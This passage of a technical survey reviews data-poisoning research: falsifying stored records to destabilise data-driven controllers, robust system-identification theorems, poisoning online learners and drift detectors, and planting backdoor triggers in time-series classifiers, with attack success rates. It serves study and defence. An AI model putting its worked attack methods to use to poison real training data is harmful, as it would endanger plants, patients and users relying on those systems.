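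In the heater example, a shift of δ = −2 makes 0.7 look like −1.3. To stabilise the false system, the engineer needs −1.3 + 0.5*K* to lie between −1 and 1, so *K* must be between 0.6 and 4.6. The middle value, 2.6, appears to bring the system to rest in one step. On the real system, it gives 0.7 + 1.3 = 2, so any deviation doubles at every step. Without a controller, the real system would have settled by itself.

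Digge and colleagues also show that 2 is the exact threshold for this kind of shift. If δ is any smaller in magnitude, at least one controller stabilises both systems. For example, δ = −1 gives a false value of −0.3, and both systems are stable with the heater off (*K* = 0).

A shift below 2 can still do harm, because the engineer may choose an unsafe controller. An engineer who tries to bring the false system to rest in one step will set −0.3 + 0.5*K* to zero, which gives the real system an eigenvalue of exactly 1, on the edge of instability. With this design method, any shift larger than 1 destabilises the real system. An attacker who doesn't know how the engineer designs controllers needs a shift of at least 2 to be sure of destabilising it.

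### Why one record must fit together

In the simplest version of the attack, the record consists of separate transitions, and the attacker changes only the next state in each. The altered record may not be trajectory-compatible, meaning no single run could have produced it.

Suppose the heater is off, there is no noise, and the real temperature goes from 1 to 0.7 to 0.49. With δ = −2, the altered transitions go from 1 to −1.3 and from 0.7 to −0.91. The state after the first step would have to be both −1.3 and 0.7, so the attack cannot take this form if the engineer stores the run as one list of states.

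In a set of separate images, an attacker can change the pixels or label of one image without having to change any other, because no two images record the same event. Two images of a 7 may differ completely without contradicting each other.

The constraint comes from how the engineer collected the data. Digge and colleagues point out that their simple version also applies when the engineer runs many independent one-step experiments. The system is the same, but the transitions no longer share states, so the table is much more like a set of images.

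However, Digge and colleagues prove that even a single consistent sequence of false states can produce the same shift in the apparent dynamics, with the same effect on every controller.

### How conspicuous the change is

The theorem requires a large change. The false value of −1.3 in the heater example describes a system whose deviations alternate in sign and grow by 30% per step. With the heater off, this value implies that a deviation of 1 would grow to about 51 in magnitude after 15 steps, whereas the real deviation would shrink to less than 0.005.

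This is unavoidable for any plant that is stable without a controller. If all the eigenvalues of *A* are less than 1 in magnitude and |δ| is at least 2, then all the eigenvalues of *A* + δ*I* are greater than 1 in magnitude, by the inequality used in the proof. An engineer who knows that the plant settles when left alone therefore has a strong reason to reject the record.

Digge and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated chemical reactor, using 15 steps of data and δ = −2. The false states diverged clearly from the true ones after a few steps. The controller still appeared stable in the design software, but the simulated reactor became unstable. The attack also worked when they added small measurement errors, which the theorem does not cover. They suggest that an attacker who could estimate the most vulnerable directions might need much smaller changes, since one unstable eigenvalue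 is enough to cause failure, but they leave this to future work.

The theorem is therefore most worrying for automated design, where software builds a controller from data and nobody checks whether the data are physically plausible.

### What an engineer cannot learn from the record alone

Plausibility checks rely on knowledge from outside the dataset. Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) prove in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* that guaranteed detection requires some such knowledge. If an attacker can alter even one sensor's stored readings, no test on the dataset alone is certain to detect every attack.

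The proof constructs two situations that produce the same dataset. Suppose a plant has two sensors, and the engineer does not know exactly what each one responds to. In the first situation, the second sensor measures pressure and nobody has altered the records. In the other, the second sensor measures pressure plus half the temperature reported by the first sensor, and an attacker has subtracted that half from the stored readings. The stored numbers are identical, so no test can tell the two situations apart. Limiting the number of sensors the attacker can reach does not solve this problem. If the engineer knew how each sensor's reading depends on the state, redundant sensors could expose a false one.

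Shinohara and colleagues also give a way to avoid the problem, which requires protecting the stored readings of some sensors. Those sensors must together carry enough information to determine the whole state. The engineer first controls the plant using only the protected data, then uses live readings from all the sensors, assumed to be uncorrupted, to learn how the unprotected readings relate to the protected ones. Once the live inputs have varied enough, the engineer can reconstruct part of the clean record exactly.

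This method places no limit on how the attacker alters the unprotected readings. But the proof assumes a system without noise, and it fails if the attacker can also falsify live readings.

### Recovering the dynamics from one corrupted run

Other theorems do not require protected sensors but limit the attacker in different ways. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026), in *RobustLDS*, consider a single trajectory of *T* states, *s* of which are false. As in an AR(1) regression, each false state corrupts two transitions, so up to 2*s* transitions are wrong. The count is lower when false states are adjacent, because they share a transition.

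Their estimator first discards transitions that contain extremely large values. It then fits *A* by least squares, while also estimating a separate correction for each remaining transition. A penalty on the corrections keeps most of them at zero, so the estimator uses them mainly where the data fit badly. If the state has *n* components and *A* has *k* nonzero entries, the error in *A* is at most of the order

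$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{n s}{T}}$$

ignoring logarithms and constants that depend on the system. The first term is the usual sampling error, which shrinks as the record grows. The second depends on the share of false states, *s*/*T*, and remains if that share stays the same. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi believe that the bound is too pessimistic for someone who wants only *A*, because for independent data the corresponding term shrinks in proportion to *s*/*T* instead of its square root. Cutting the share of false data by a factor of 100 would then cut that term by 100 instead of 10.

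The attacker can insert any false values, even ones that depend on the clean data, but must choose which times to falsify without seeing the data. The system must also be stable, and the required record length rises steeply with its persistence. For a single state with coefficient *a* between 0 and 1, one factor in that length is 1/(1 − *a*)<sup>4</sup>, which is about 120 for *a* = 0.7 and 160,000 for *a* = 0.95. The engineer also needs to know the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the true *A*, which is a strong assumption for an unknown system.

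The experiments used 50-component systems with 150 nonzero entries, records of 50 to 800 steps, and up to 10% false states. The theorem requires *T* to be larger than *k*², which is 22,500 here, so these tests provide little evidence about the bound, but they show that robust methods can work well outside the range of the proof. Ordinary least squares was among the worst methods when the data contained outliers. The most accurate method at 10% contamination filters both individual states and neighbouring pairs, but it has no error bound.

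Bhatia and colleagues proved a related result for a single AR(*d*) series in 2016. Their algorithm clips extreme values, then alternates between estimating the weights and the corruption. Because a false value affects a run of consecutive residuals, the algorithm treats the corruption in blocks. In simulations, this gave more accurate weights than treating each residual separately.

Their algorithm, where *n* is now the length of the series, tolerates a number of false values proportional to *n*/(*d* log *n*). For *d* = 5 and 10,000 readings, this is about 217, but the theorem multiplies it by an unspecified constant that may be small. Within that limit, the estimation error shrinks towards zero roughly as √(*d* log *n*/*n*). The tolerated share of false values falls slowly as the series grows, whereas the same paper's result for ordinary regression with independent rows tolerates corruption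 of a fixed share of the target values, however long the table is.

The 2016 theorem also requires the attacker to choose which times to corrupt without seeing the data. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi note that its proof also seems to require the false values to be independent of the noise, which would exclude an attacker who reads the record before choosing the false values.

### Many separate runs

Kanakeri and Mitra (2025), in *Outlier-Robust Linear System Identification Under Heavy-tailed Noise*, assume that an engineer can restart the system and record *N* independent runs, all starting from zero. An attacker can inspect all the runs and then corrupt a small share η of them in any way.

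The method sorts the runs into groups, estimates *A* separately in each group by least squares, and takes a form of median of the results. Suppose there are 100 runs in 20 groups of five. An attacker who corrupts four runs can spoil at most four of the 20 estimates, and the median stays close to the other 16. For a state with *d* components, the error is at most of the order

$$d^{3/2}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \sqrt{\eta}\right)$$

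again leaving out logarithms and constants that depend on the system. The attacker can choose which runs to corrupt because a false state in one run has no effect on any other. Each run plays the role of one image in a static dataset, and methods designed for independent data apply again.

The guarantee applies to an estimator that uses only the last transition of each run, so 1,000 runs of 100 steps supply 1,000 transitions instead of 100,000. The share of corrupted runs it tolerates falls at least as fast as 1/*d*². The method also needs a restart for each run, and many systems cannot be restarted. Kim and Lavaei (2026), in *System Identification under Noise and Attack Regimes*, give the examples of power systems, where resets can cause massive downtime, and human patients. Kanakeri and Mitra leave the case of a single trajectory open.

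### When the attack enters the system itself

If the attacker instead disturbs the real system and the record is accurate, as with an innovation outlier, an engineer can recover *A* exactly from a finite record. Kim and Lavaei (2024) prove this in *Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances*, even for disturbances that are large and all push in the same direction.

For example, if a system with coefficient 0.7 starts at rest, an attacker can either push the real state up by 10 or write a false 10 in the log.

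| | Recorded states | Transitions that contradict 0.7 | Transitions that confirm 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real push | 0, 10, 7, 4.9, 3.43 | 0 to 10 | 10 to 7, 7 to 4.9, 4.9 to 3.43 |
| False reading | 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0 to 10, 10 to 0 | None |

After the push, the system evolves according to its true dynamics, which gives the learner several correct examples. The false reading gives it none, because transitions from 0 to 0 fit any coefficient. Propagation spreads the effect of the attack, but it also gives the learner information that a system at rest would not.

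To use this information, the engineer minimises the sum of absolute errors instead of squared errors. Suppose the recorded states are 10, 7, 14.9, 10.43 and 7.3, with a push of 10 at the second step. The push raises the least-squares estimate to about 0.85. Minimising absolute errors gives 0.7, because three of the four transitions fit that value and together outweigh the fourth.

The proof assumes that an attack occurs at each step with a fixed probability *p* below 0.5. The attacker can choose the size and direction of each push using everything that has happened so far, but cannot choose when the opportunities arise. The record length that guarantees recovery is proportional to

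$$\frac{d}{p\,(1-2p)^2}$$

apart from logarithms and constants that depend on the system. This length is smallest when *p* is 1/6. With rarer attacks, the engineer has to wait longer for informative movements, and with more frequent ones there are fewer clean transitions to learn from. In simulations, the method recovered the system exactly with *p* as high as 0.47 but failed at 0.5, while least squares failed throughout.

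An attacker who can act at every step defeats the method. In Kim and Lavaei's example, the system's coefficient and starting state are both between 0 and 1, and the attacker always pushes by 1 in the direction opposite to the current state. The state then changes sign at every step, so any sensible estimate of the coefficient is negative.

Two other assumptions make the engineer's task easier. The attacks must excite every direction of the state, which a careful attacker would have no reason to do. The system must also have no noise between attacks, so the clean transitions fit the true dynamics exactly.

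In their 2026 paper, Kim and Lavaei consider ordinary noise as well as attacks. They prove that no method based on minimising a single convex loss, such as squared or absolute error, can be relied on to find the true system when symmetric noise and attacks occur together. They instead minimise absolute errors to identify the attacked transitions, remove those transitions, and apply least squares to the rest. This works well if the attacks are much larger than the noise. Smaller attacks are harder to distinguish from noise, and each mistake in identifying them adds to the possible error. *Defense Filters for Robust Learning of Partially Observed Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives error bounds for systems whose full state the engineer cannot measure, again for attack probabilities below 0.5.

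### The attacker that the theorems leave out

| Result | What the attacker alters | Choice of times or runs | What the engineer needs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and colleagues | Values in one recorded series | Made without seeing the data | A long series with few false values | Error tends to zero |
| Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi | States in one record | Made without seeing the data | A stable system with few nonzero coefficients | Error limited by the share of false states |
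| Kanakeri and Mitra | Whole runs | Unrestricted, up to a small share | Many independent runs | Error limited by the share of false runs |
| Kim and Lavaei (2024) | The real system | Random, less than half the time | An accurate record and no other noise | Exact recovery |
| Kim and Lavaei (2026) | The real system | Random, less than half the time | An accurate record and attacks much larger than the noise | Error close to that from clean data |
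| Shinohara and colleagues | Stored readings from unprotected sensors | Unrestricted | Protected sensors, honest live readings and no noise | Exact reconstruction of part of the record |

None of these theorems covers an intruder who reads the only log of a noisy plant before deciding which entries to falsify. This attacker is realistic, since anyone who can edit a stored file can usually read it first.

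The choice of which times to corrupt matters because some transitions carry much more information than others. A plant may stay close to its normal state for most of a year and make only five large excursions, which provide most of the information in the record about its dynamics. Falsifying 2% of the entries at random will probably leave most of these excursions intact, but an attacker who has read the log can choose the 2% so as to erase all five.

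For regression on independent data, Bhatia and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm that keeps the error within a fixed multiple of the noise level, even when the attacker sees everything before corrupting the target values. Russo reports a view from later work on regression that no method is likely to eliminate the error against such an attacker. No one has yet proved even the weaker guarantee of a bounded error for a single noisy trajectory with no protected data.

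## Theory and tests of models that keep learning from a stream

Those theorems assume that engineers fit a model once, to a finished record. An intrusion detector or a spam filter may instead update with every item it receives. An attacker can then watch the effect of one false item before choosing the next, and each false item alters the model that will process all later items.

### Memory in the data and memory in the model

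The order of the data can matter in such a system for two reasons. Successive readings may depend on each other, as with hourly electricity demand. Each version of the model also depends on the one before it, even if the data are unrelated, because each update starts from the result of the last one.

The order in which a learner receives values can change its final estimate, even when the values don't help to predict each other. For example, a learner might start with an estimate of 0 and move it 10% of the way towards each new value. If it receives 1 and then 0, the estimate rises to 0.1 and falls back to 0.09. If it receives 0 and then 1, the estimate ends at 0.1.

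In most research on poisoning online learners, earlier data affect later results only through the model's memory. Zhang and colleagues use independent data points, and several other studies use photographs or handwritten digits in random order. These studies show how an attacker can exploit a series of updates, but not what happens when the data are a real time series.

### Dragging a detector off centre

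The clearest mathematics concerns the centroid detector that Kloft and Laskov analysed. Like the sphere-drawing detector of Barreno and colleagues, it accepts a new point *x* if it lies within a distance *r* of the average, *c*, of *n* past points, but it updates that centre after every point:

$$c' = c + \frac{1}{n}(x - c)$$

The centre moves by 1/*n* of the distance to the new point, so more distant points move it more. But the detector rejects anything further away than *r*, so the attacker's best choice is a point on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the intrusion the attacker wants accepted. That point moves the centre, and the accepted region with it, by *r*/*n*.

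How far the centre travels depends on what the detector remembers. If it remembers everything, *n* grows by one with each point, and each new point counts for less. After *i* attack points, the centre has moved *D* radii, where

$$D = \frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+i} \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

The attacker therefore needs at least *n*(e<sup>*D*</sup> − 1) points, a number that grows exponentially with the distance *D*. If *n* stays fixed, every point moves the centre by the same amount, so *D* is *i*/*n*.

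| Distance to move the centre | Points needed, full memory (*n* = 1,000 at the start) | Points needed, fixed memory (*n* = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | About 200 | 180 |
| 1 radius | About 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | About 19,000 | 3,000 |

Keeping every point is much safer over long distances, but the detector then adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes in traffic. Kloft and Laskov therefore looked for a safer way to remove points. The formula above in effect removes an average point each time. If a random point is removed instead, the centre moves at the same speed on average. Removing the oldest point is no safer, because it usually lies behind the moving centre.

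Another rule removes the stored point nearest to the new one, which keeps the memory varied. In simulations with 100 stored points, the centre still moved at a steady rate under this rule. With high-dimensional data, it moved faster than under the average rule.

### Limiting the attacker's share of traffic

These results assume that the attacker sends all the new data. On a busy website, normal visitors send most of it, and their requests pull the centre back. Suppose the attacker sends a share ν of the points and the normal ones average out at the original centre. Once the centre has moved *D* radii, each attack point pushes it forward by 1/*n* of a radius, and each normal point pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average. The two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν)*D*, so the expected displacement never exceeds

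$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by only about 0.05 radii, however long the attack lasts. To move it a full radius, the attacker needs half the traffic.

This calculation assumes that the detector always accepts normal points. In practice, as the accepted region moves, some normal points fall outside it and stop pulling the centre back. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to monitor the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of normal points that the detector rejects. If it exceeds a limit α, the operator restores a safe version of the model and suspends learning. The bound then becomes

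$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

With 5% of the traffic and a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before.

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 real requests to a web server and 20 types of exploit, which they disguised as ordinary requests. With full control of the data and a detector holding 250 points, the attacker never had to replace more than 35% of the points. With limited control, the formula predicted that the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. For one exploit predicted to need 15.2%, a simulated attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

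The bound was therefore accurate, but the exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region. At that distance, full memory offers little extra protection, as the first row of the table shows. The experiment also drew the requests at random from a pool, which removed any daily pattern in the traffic.

### Poisoning as a control problem

The edge-of-the-region attack is simple because the best next step is also the best step in the long run. For most learners, the attacker has to choose between the two. Zhang and colleagues describe the choice in the language of control engineering, with the learner as the system and the false data as the control input. At each step, the learner's parameters θ change according to a known rule:

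$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, a_t)$$

Here *a<sub>t</sub>* is the training item after the attacker has altered it from its true value, *z<sub>t</sub>*. The attacker wants to minimise the total cost

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \big[\lambda\, g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t) + g_{\text{per}}(z_t, a_t)\big]$$

The first term in the brackets measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, and the second measures the size of the alteration. The weight λ balances them, and γ, which is slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less. An alteration adds to the second term only at the step when it is made, but it helps the attacker through all the later values of θ.

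The attacker does not know the future items, but can sample plausible ones from those seen so far. The attacker uses these samples to plan a sequence of alterations, carries out only the first, and plans again when the next real item arrives. Engineers call this method model predictive control.

In one test, the learner tracked the centres of two clusters of numbers, at −1 and +1. Its estimates started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to push them outwards to −3 and +3. The total costs after 500 steps were:

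| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy, counting only the current step's cost | 3,372 |
| Planning 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
| Strategy learned by trial and error before the attack | 1,267 |
| Clairvoyant, knowing the whole stream | 1,256 |

The planning attacker made large changes early on to move the estimates quickly, then needed only small ones to hold them in place. The greedy attacker made no such early changes. On ten further tasks with real datasets, the planning attacker matched the clairvoyant attacker in all seven where it looked 80 steps ahead. It did worse in the other three, where limited computing time allowed it to look only 20 steps ahead.

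Planning also beat the greedy approach in Chen and Zhu's attack on an oscillating series, but there each change affected later values of the series. In this experiment the items were independent, so a change could affect later steps only through the model. Knowing future items added little because their distribution never changed.

### A critical strength, and the effect of batch size

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, studied an attacker who alters labels instead of inputs. A linear model learns from a stream of data that arrives in batches, and the attacker moves each label part of the way from its true value to a false one. The parameter *C* sets the penalty for these changes, so a lower *C* makes the attack stronger.

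With very large batches, the model's weights settle a fraction *d* of the way from the correct weights to the attacker's target:

$$d = \frac{1}{C+1}$$

Suppose the attacker wants the model to give the opposite of every correct answer, so the target weights are −*w*, where *w* is the correct weights. The model's weights then settle at (1 − 2*d*)*w*. While *d* is below one half, they point in the same direction as *w* and every classification is correct. Once *d* passes one half, which happens at *C* = 1, they point the opposite way and accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. A small increase in the attacker's strength near this point can therefore have a very large effect on accuracy, even though the weights change smoothly.

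In smaller batches of *P* items, a greedy attacker does better:

$$d = \frac{1}{\frac{P}{P+2}\,C + 1}$$

At *C* = 1, a batch size of 1 gives 1/(1/3 + 1) = 0.75, and a batch size of 10 gives 1/(10/12 + 1) ≈ 0.55.

| Batch size | *d* when *C* = 1 | Price at which *d* is one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 1.2 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 1 |

The attacker in this model applies the same fraction to every label in a batch. With one item per batch, the attacker can choose the fraction to suit that item, but with many items the fraction has to be a compromise. An attacker who can set each label separately gets the single-item result at any batch size, so larger batches protect only against attackers who must use one fraction for the whole batch. Clean data protect more than larger batches do. If the attacker can alter only a tenth of the items in very large batches, the effect is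 the same as raising *C* tenfold, and *d* at *C* = 1 drops to about 0.09.

Greedy attacks nearly matched clairvoyant ones here, in apparent conflict with Zhang and colleagues, but the two papers use "greedy" differently. Margiotta and colleagues' greedy attacker counts the damage one step ahead and multiplies it by a large weight, set by how slowly the model forgets. That weight was about 50 in their simulations of the linear model. A short-sighted attacker can therefore do well if a single number summarises the long-run value of moving the model.

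Tests on handwritten digits and photographs of cats and dogs showed the same sudden loss of accuracy, in models ranging from logistic regression to large image networks in which only the last layer kept learning. None of these models had defences. Margiotta and colleagues leave streams whose data are correlated over time to future work.

### Preparing a model to fail in one update

An operator who monitors accuracy could stop a gradual attack before it did much harm. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack designed to evade this monitoring. In the first phase, the altered data keep accuracy roughly steady while making the model increasingly sensitive to one future batch. When the model trains on that batch, its accuracy collapses in a single update.

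In the best-known result, an image classifier went through 1,000 preparatory updates. One more update, on a batch of unaltered images, then cut its accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%. Without the preparation, a single poisoned batch lowered accuracy only from 83.38% to 72.07%.

That experiment simulated federated learning, in which many devices compute updates to a shared model and send those instead of their data. The attacker could alter the updates directly. When the attacker could alter only the training images, the final update lowered accuracy by at most 12 percentage points, and by about 2 to 6 points when the attacker altered only a tenth of each batch. The headline figure is therefore a poor guide to what someone falsifying sensor readings could do.

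Pang and colleagues also tested two defences, gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, and anomaly detection. Under the attack that had reduced accuracy to 27.66%, accuracy was 69.54% with a clipping limit ten times tighter and 80.98% with one a hundred times tighter. But tight limits also slow ordinary learning. Four anomaly detectors rated the images from the preparation phase as less unusual than those from an ordinary poisoning attack.

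This attack depends on the order of the data more than any other in this section, because the sensitive batch has to come after the preparation. Shuffling the data before training would disrupt it, but a model that must learn from each batch as it arrives can't hold batches back to shuffle them.

### Filters and guarantees

Wang and colleagues examined a more common defence, which discards suspicious items before the model learns from them. A filter that only limits the size of the inputs proved weak, because the attacker can still steer the model to any chosen target, and the number of points required grows only with the logarithm of the precision wanted. Slab, the best filter they tested, draws a line between the centres of the two classes and rejects items too far from their own class's centre along that line, where they can do most to confuse the two classes.

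The attacker's success also depends on how hard the task is to learn. Wang and colleagues give two extreme examples in which the attacker adds one point for every ten clean ones. If the inputs are +1 or −1 and the label is the sign, the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean points, because the model learns the whole rule from each clean point. If the model learns about only one of 10,000 separate features from each clean point, the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million.

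Experiments on four datasets, with 10% of the stream poisoned, followed the same pattern. The attacks did the least harm on a simple medical dataset and the most on film reviews. The best filter settings usually kept 70% or 90% of the clean items, because stricter settings discarded too much of what the model needed to learn. However, Wang and colleagues set up the filters using clean data that the attacker could not touch, and never updated the filters afterwards.

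*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) allows the attacker more freedom than earlier theory did, providing guarantees against attackers who watch the learner and adjust their poison as the learner trains. At each step, the learner receives a poisoned point with probability ε, and otherwise a clean one from a fixed distribution. The guarantee covers any strategy for choosing poisoned points from a permitted set.

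*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) considers a model that learns one task after another while an attacker who knows its current state poisons some of the tasks. The attacker has a limited budget for each attacked task and can either shift the data in one direction or add noise. With a defence that checks each task against others, the model still converges if the number of attacked tasks grows more slowly than the total number of tasks. Ten attacked tasks out of the first 100 and 100 out of the first 10,000 would fit that condition, but a constant 10% would not.

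Attacks that build up over time have been studied less than these results might suggest. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) still lists online and accumulative poisoning as subjects for future research.

### Real change and false change

A fixed filter or a fixed clean distribution makes the defender's task easier, but models usually learn online because of concept drift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) defines drift to include changes in the data themselves and in the relationship between the inputs and the label. For example, shoppers' tastes may change, or a damaged sensor may start to give different readings.

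Drift is a security problem for the centroid detector because a shorter memory speeds up both its adaptation to real changes and an attacker's progress by the same factor. Suppose normal traffic shifts permanently by half a radius and the detector continues to accept all of it. With a memory of 1,000 points, the centre covers half of that shift after about 690 new points. With a memory of 100, it does so after 69. An attacker who controls all the new data can move the centre half a radius with 500 points in the first case and 50 in the second.

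Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic helps, because the bound ν/(1 − ν) does not depend on the length of the memory. A fast learner reaches this bound sooner but does not exceed it on average. The false-alarm limit is harder to reconcile with drift, because when normal traffic changes, the detector starts rejecting legitimate requests, and the rising false-alarm rate suspends learning just when the detector most needs to update.

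Many systems use a drift detector, a separate program that monitors the stream or the classifier's errors, to determine when to replace the classifier. When the detector reaches a warning level, the system starts saving recent items. At a higher level, it trains a new classifier on them and switches to it. An attacker who triggers this process with false data may therefore also supply much of the new classifier's training set.

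Korycki and Krawczyk divide such attacks into two types:

| | Instance-based attack | Concept-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker sends | Separate corrupted items, such as ones with flipped labels | A group of items that together look like a new, consistent pattern |
| Main effect | Slows or exaggerates adaptation to real drift | Triggers false adaptation, or cancels adaptation to real drift |
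| Can outlier filters help? | Sometimes, at low rates | No, because the items support each other |
| What the attacker needs to know | Relatively little | A good deal about the real data |

Both types can also waste money. If an operator pays experts to label the most informative new items, false items that look novel will use up part of the budget, even if the experts recognise them as fake.

Their proposed remedy is a trainable drift detector built on a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that compresses its inputs and then reconstructs them. If the network reconstructs new batches much less accurately than old ones, the data have probably changed. Two additions are meant to keep poisoned items from corrupting the network. One reduces the influence of extreme items on each update, and the other switches off inputs that look like noise.

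Korycki and Krawczyk compared the new detector with five existing drift detectors on twelve streams, each with 1 million to 9.6 million items. In the instance-based tests, they flipped the labels of 5% to 25% of items. In the concept-based tests, they inserted 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 items each. Even 100 patterns make up only about 2.5% of a million-item stream, yet these attacks did more damage than the flipped labels. The new detector ranked first on every stream in both tests, and its accuracy did not fall sharply even with 25% of labels flipped.

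The ranking is more informative than the scores. The paper defines its main measure as the share of accuracy lost, so lower should be better, but its tables treat higher values as better. The attacks were also fairly mild, since they flipped labels at random, generated the false patterns with standard software, and were not designed to defeat this detector.

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked malware classifiers together with their accompanying drift detectors in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. They found that attacks built for the classifiers work differently against the detectors, so evaluating the classifier alone does not show how secure the combination is.

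Korycki and Krawczyk expect real drift to become steadily more common in the stream, and attacks to come in bursts that make up a small part of it. An attacker could avoid that pattern by introducing a slow, persistent change. If the false items matched what real drift would produce, no test on the stream alone could distinguish them. Shinohara and colleagues proved a similar result for stored records. The operator would need outside evidence, such as a sample of labels checked by hand.

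## Experiments on time-series classifiers and event sequences

Many classifiers, unlike online learners, train only once on a fixed set of complete recordings, each with its own label. Hospitals can use these models to classify heartbeats, and smartwatches can use them to recognise gestures. They are the time-series models most like image classifiers, so experiments on them can show whether order within an example matters when the examples are separate.

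### Planting a backdoor in labelled recordings

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 heartbeat recordings, each labelled "normal" or "abnormal". An attacker picks 100 abnormal ones, adds the same faint wave to each, and changes their labels to "normal". A classifier trained on this set may learn to treat the wave as a sign of a normal heartbeat. The attacker can then add the wave to any abnormal heartbeat to make the classifier label it "normal".

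The procedure is the same as for images, and the two main measures also come from image research. A poisoning rate of 10% means that the attacker altered a tenth of the training examples. The attack success rate is the share of test examples carrying the trigger that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test examples that it labels correctly. The attack success rate means little without clean accuracy, because a classifier that puts everything in the chosen class has a success rate of 100%.

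### Attacks with and without control of training

Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification*, found that most existing backdoor methods failed on time series. Their attack, TimeTrojan, looks for the time steps that most affect the classifier's output, then searches for effective values to put there. In tests on six types of neural classifier and six datasets, it had a 100% success rate in most cases, with no loss of accuracy on clean data.

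Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain*, later ran TimeTrojan on three small datasets with five classifiers. The attack's average success rates were 100%, 89.5% and 95.7%, but some classifiers lost a lot of accuracy. On smartwatch recordings of racket sports, one network's clean accuracy fell from 82.0% to 52.5%. The search took about 34 hours to produce triggers for 352 gesture recordings.

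Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*, used a second neural network, called a generator, to write a different trigger for each recording. They limited each change to 10% of the recording's range and poisoned 10% of the training examples. Their tests covered 13 datasets and three classifiers, under two assumptions about the attacker's access:

| Attacker's access | Average success rate | Average loss of clean accuracy |
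|---|---|---|
| Controls the whole training process | About 99% | About 2 points |
| Can only poison the data | 81.6% | About 5 points |

The second row better represents data poisoning. An attacker who controls training can keep adjusting the generator and the classifier to suit each other, while a data poisoner has to fix the triggers before the victim starts training. The data poisoner still needs the generator afterward to create triggers for new recordings.

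Dong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanTime*, consider an attacker who has no training data but can alter a trained model. The attacker takes unrelated time series and adjusts them until the model assigns some to each class. They then train the model further on these substitutes, with and without the trigger, to plant the backdoor. The victim's own data remain clean, so this is model tampering rather than data poisoning.

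Across eight datasets and four classifiers, a fixed trigger succeeded 86.3% of the time on average, while clean accuracy fell from 81.8% to 73.9%. The averages include some cases in which the attack ruined the model's clean accuracy. On one dataset with four classes, a classifier's accuracy dropped from 100% to 25.9%, while the success rate was 100% for all five triggers tested. A model that put every recording in the same class would produce about the same figures.

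### Why triggers borrowed from images did badly

Jiang and colleagues cite a 99% success rate for a trigger that stamps a small checkerboard on images of handwritten digits, with 10% of the images poisoned. They built two rough equivalents for time series, which replaced 5% of a recording's values with its highest and lowest values in alternation. One put this pattern at the start of the recording, and the other put it over peaks or troughs. Both succeeded only 42% to 62% of the time, depending on the dataset and classifier.

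Adding a faint hum along the whole recording, like power-line interference, raised this to between 64% and 81%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that good triggers are smooth and extend across the signal. They also argue that time series are harder to attack than images because they have fewer values, which leaves less room to hide a pattern.

Neither explanation fits all the evidence. The hum and the block differed in extent as well as smoothness, because the hum altered every reading and the block only one in twenty. When Dong and colleagues compared similar triggers in their attack on already trained models, the order reversed, with the fixed trigger succeeding 86.3% of the time and the power-line patterns only about 67%.

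The experiments by Huang and colleagues can be used to check whether the number of altered values matters. Their version of an image trigger replaced 15 consecutive readings with random noise. They also tried their own attack, FreqBack, and projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard inference-time method that adjusts each recording in small steps towards the attacker's class. The table gives success rates averaged over five classifiers, and its last column shows FreqBack without its frequency guidance.

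| Dataset | Training examples | Values per example | Noise segment | PGD | FreqBack | FreqBack, no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic web traffic | 1,200 | 200 | 71.0% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| Greenhouse gases | 320 | 200 | 85.3% | 86.3% | 96.3% | 95.0% |
| Stock prices | 320 | 200 | 56.3% | 88.8% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| Household devices | 8,926 | 96 | 86.4% | 74.2% | 98.6% | Not tested |
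| Activity monitoring | 220 | 618 | 63.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% | 94.5% |
| Racket sports | 242 | 180 | 71.5% | 73.8% | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| Gestures | 352 | 945 | 44.8% | 62.0% | 91.1% | 88.2% |
| Eye state, from brain signals | 320 | 2,800 | 85.0% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.0% |

The noise segment worked best on the household-device data, which has the fewest values per example, and worst on the gesture data, which has more values per example than a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit. So a shortage of values can't be the whole reason that image triggers fail on time series.

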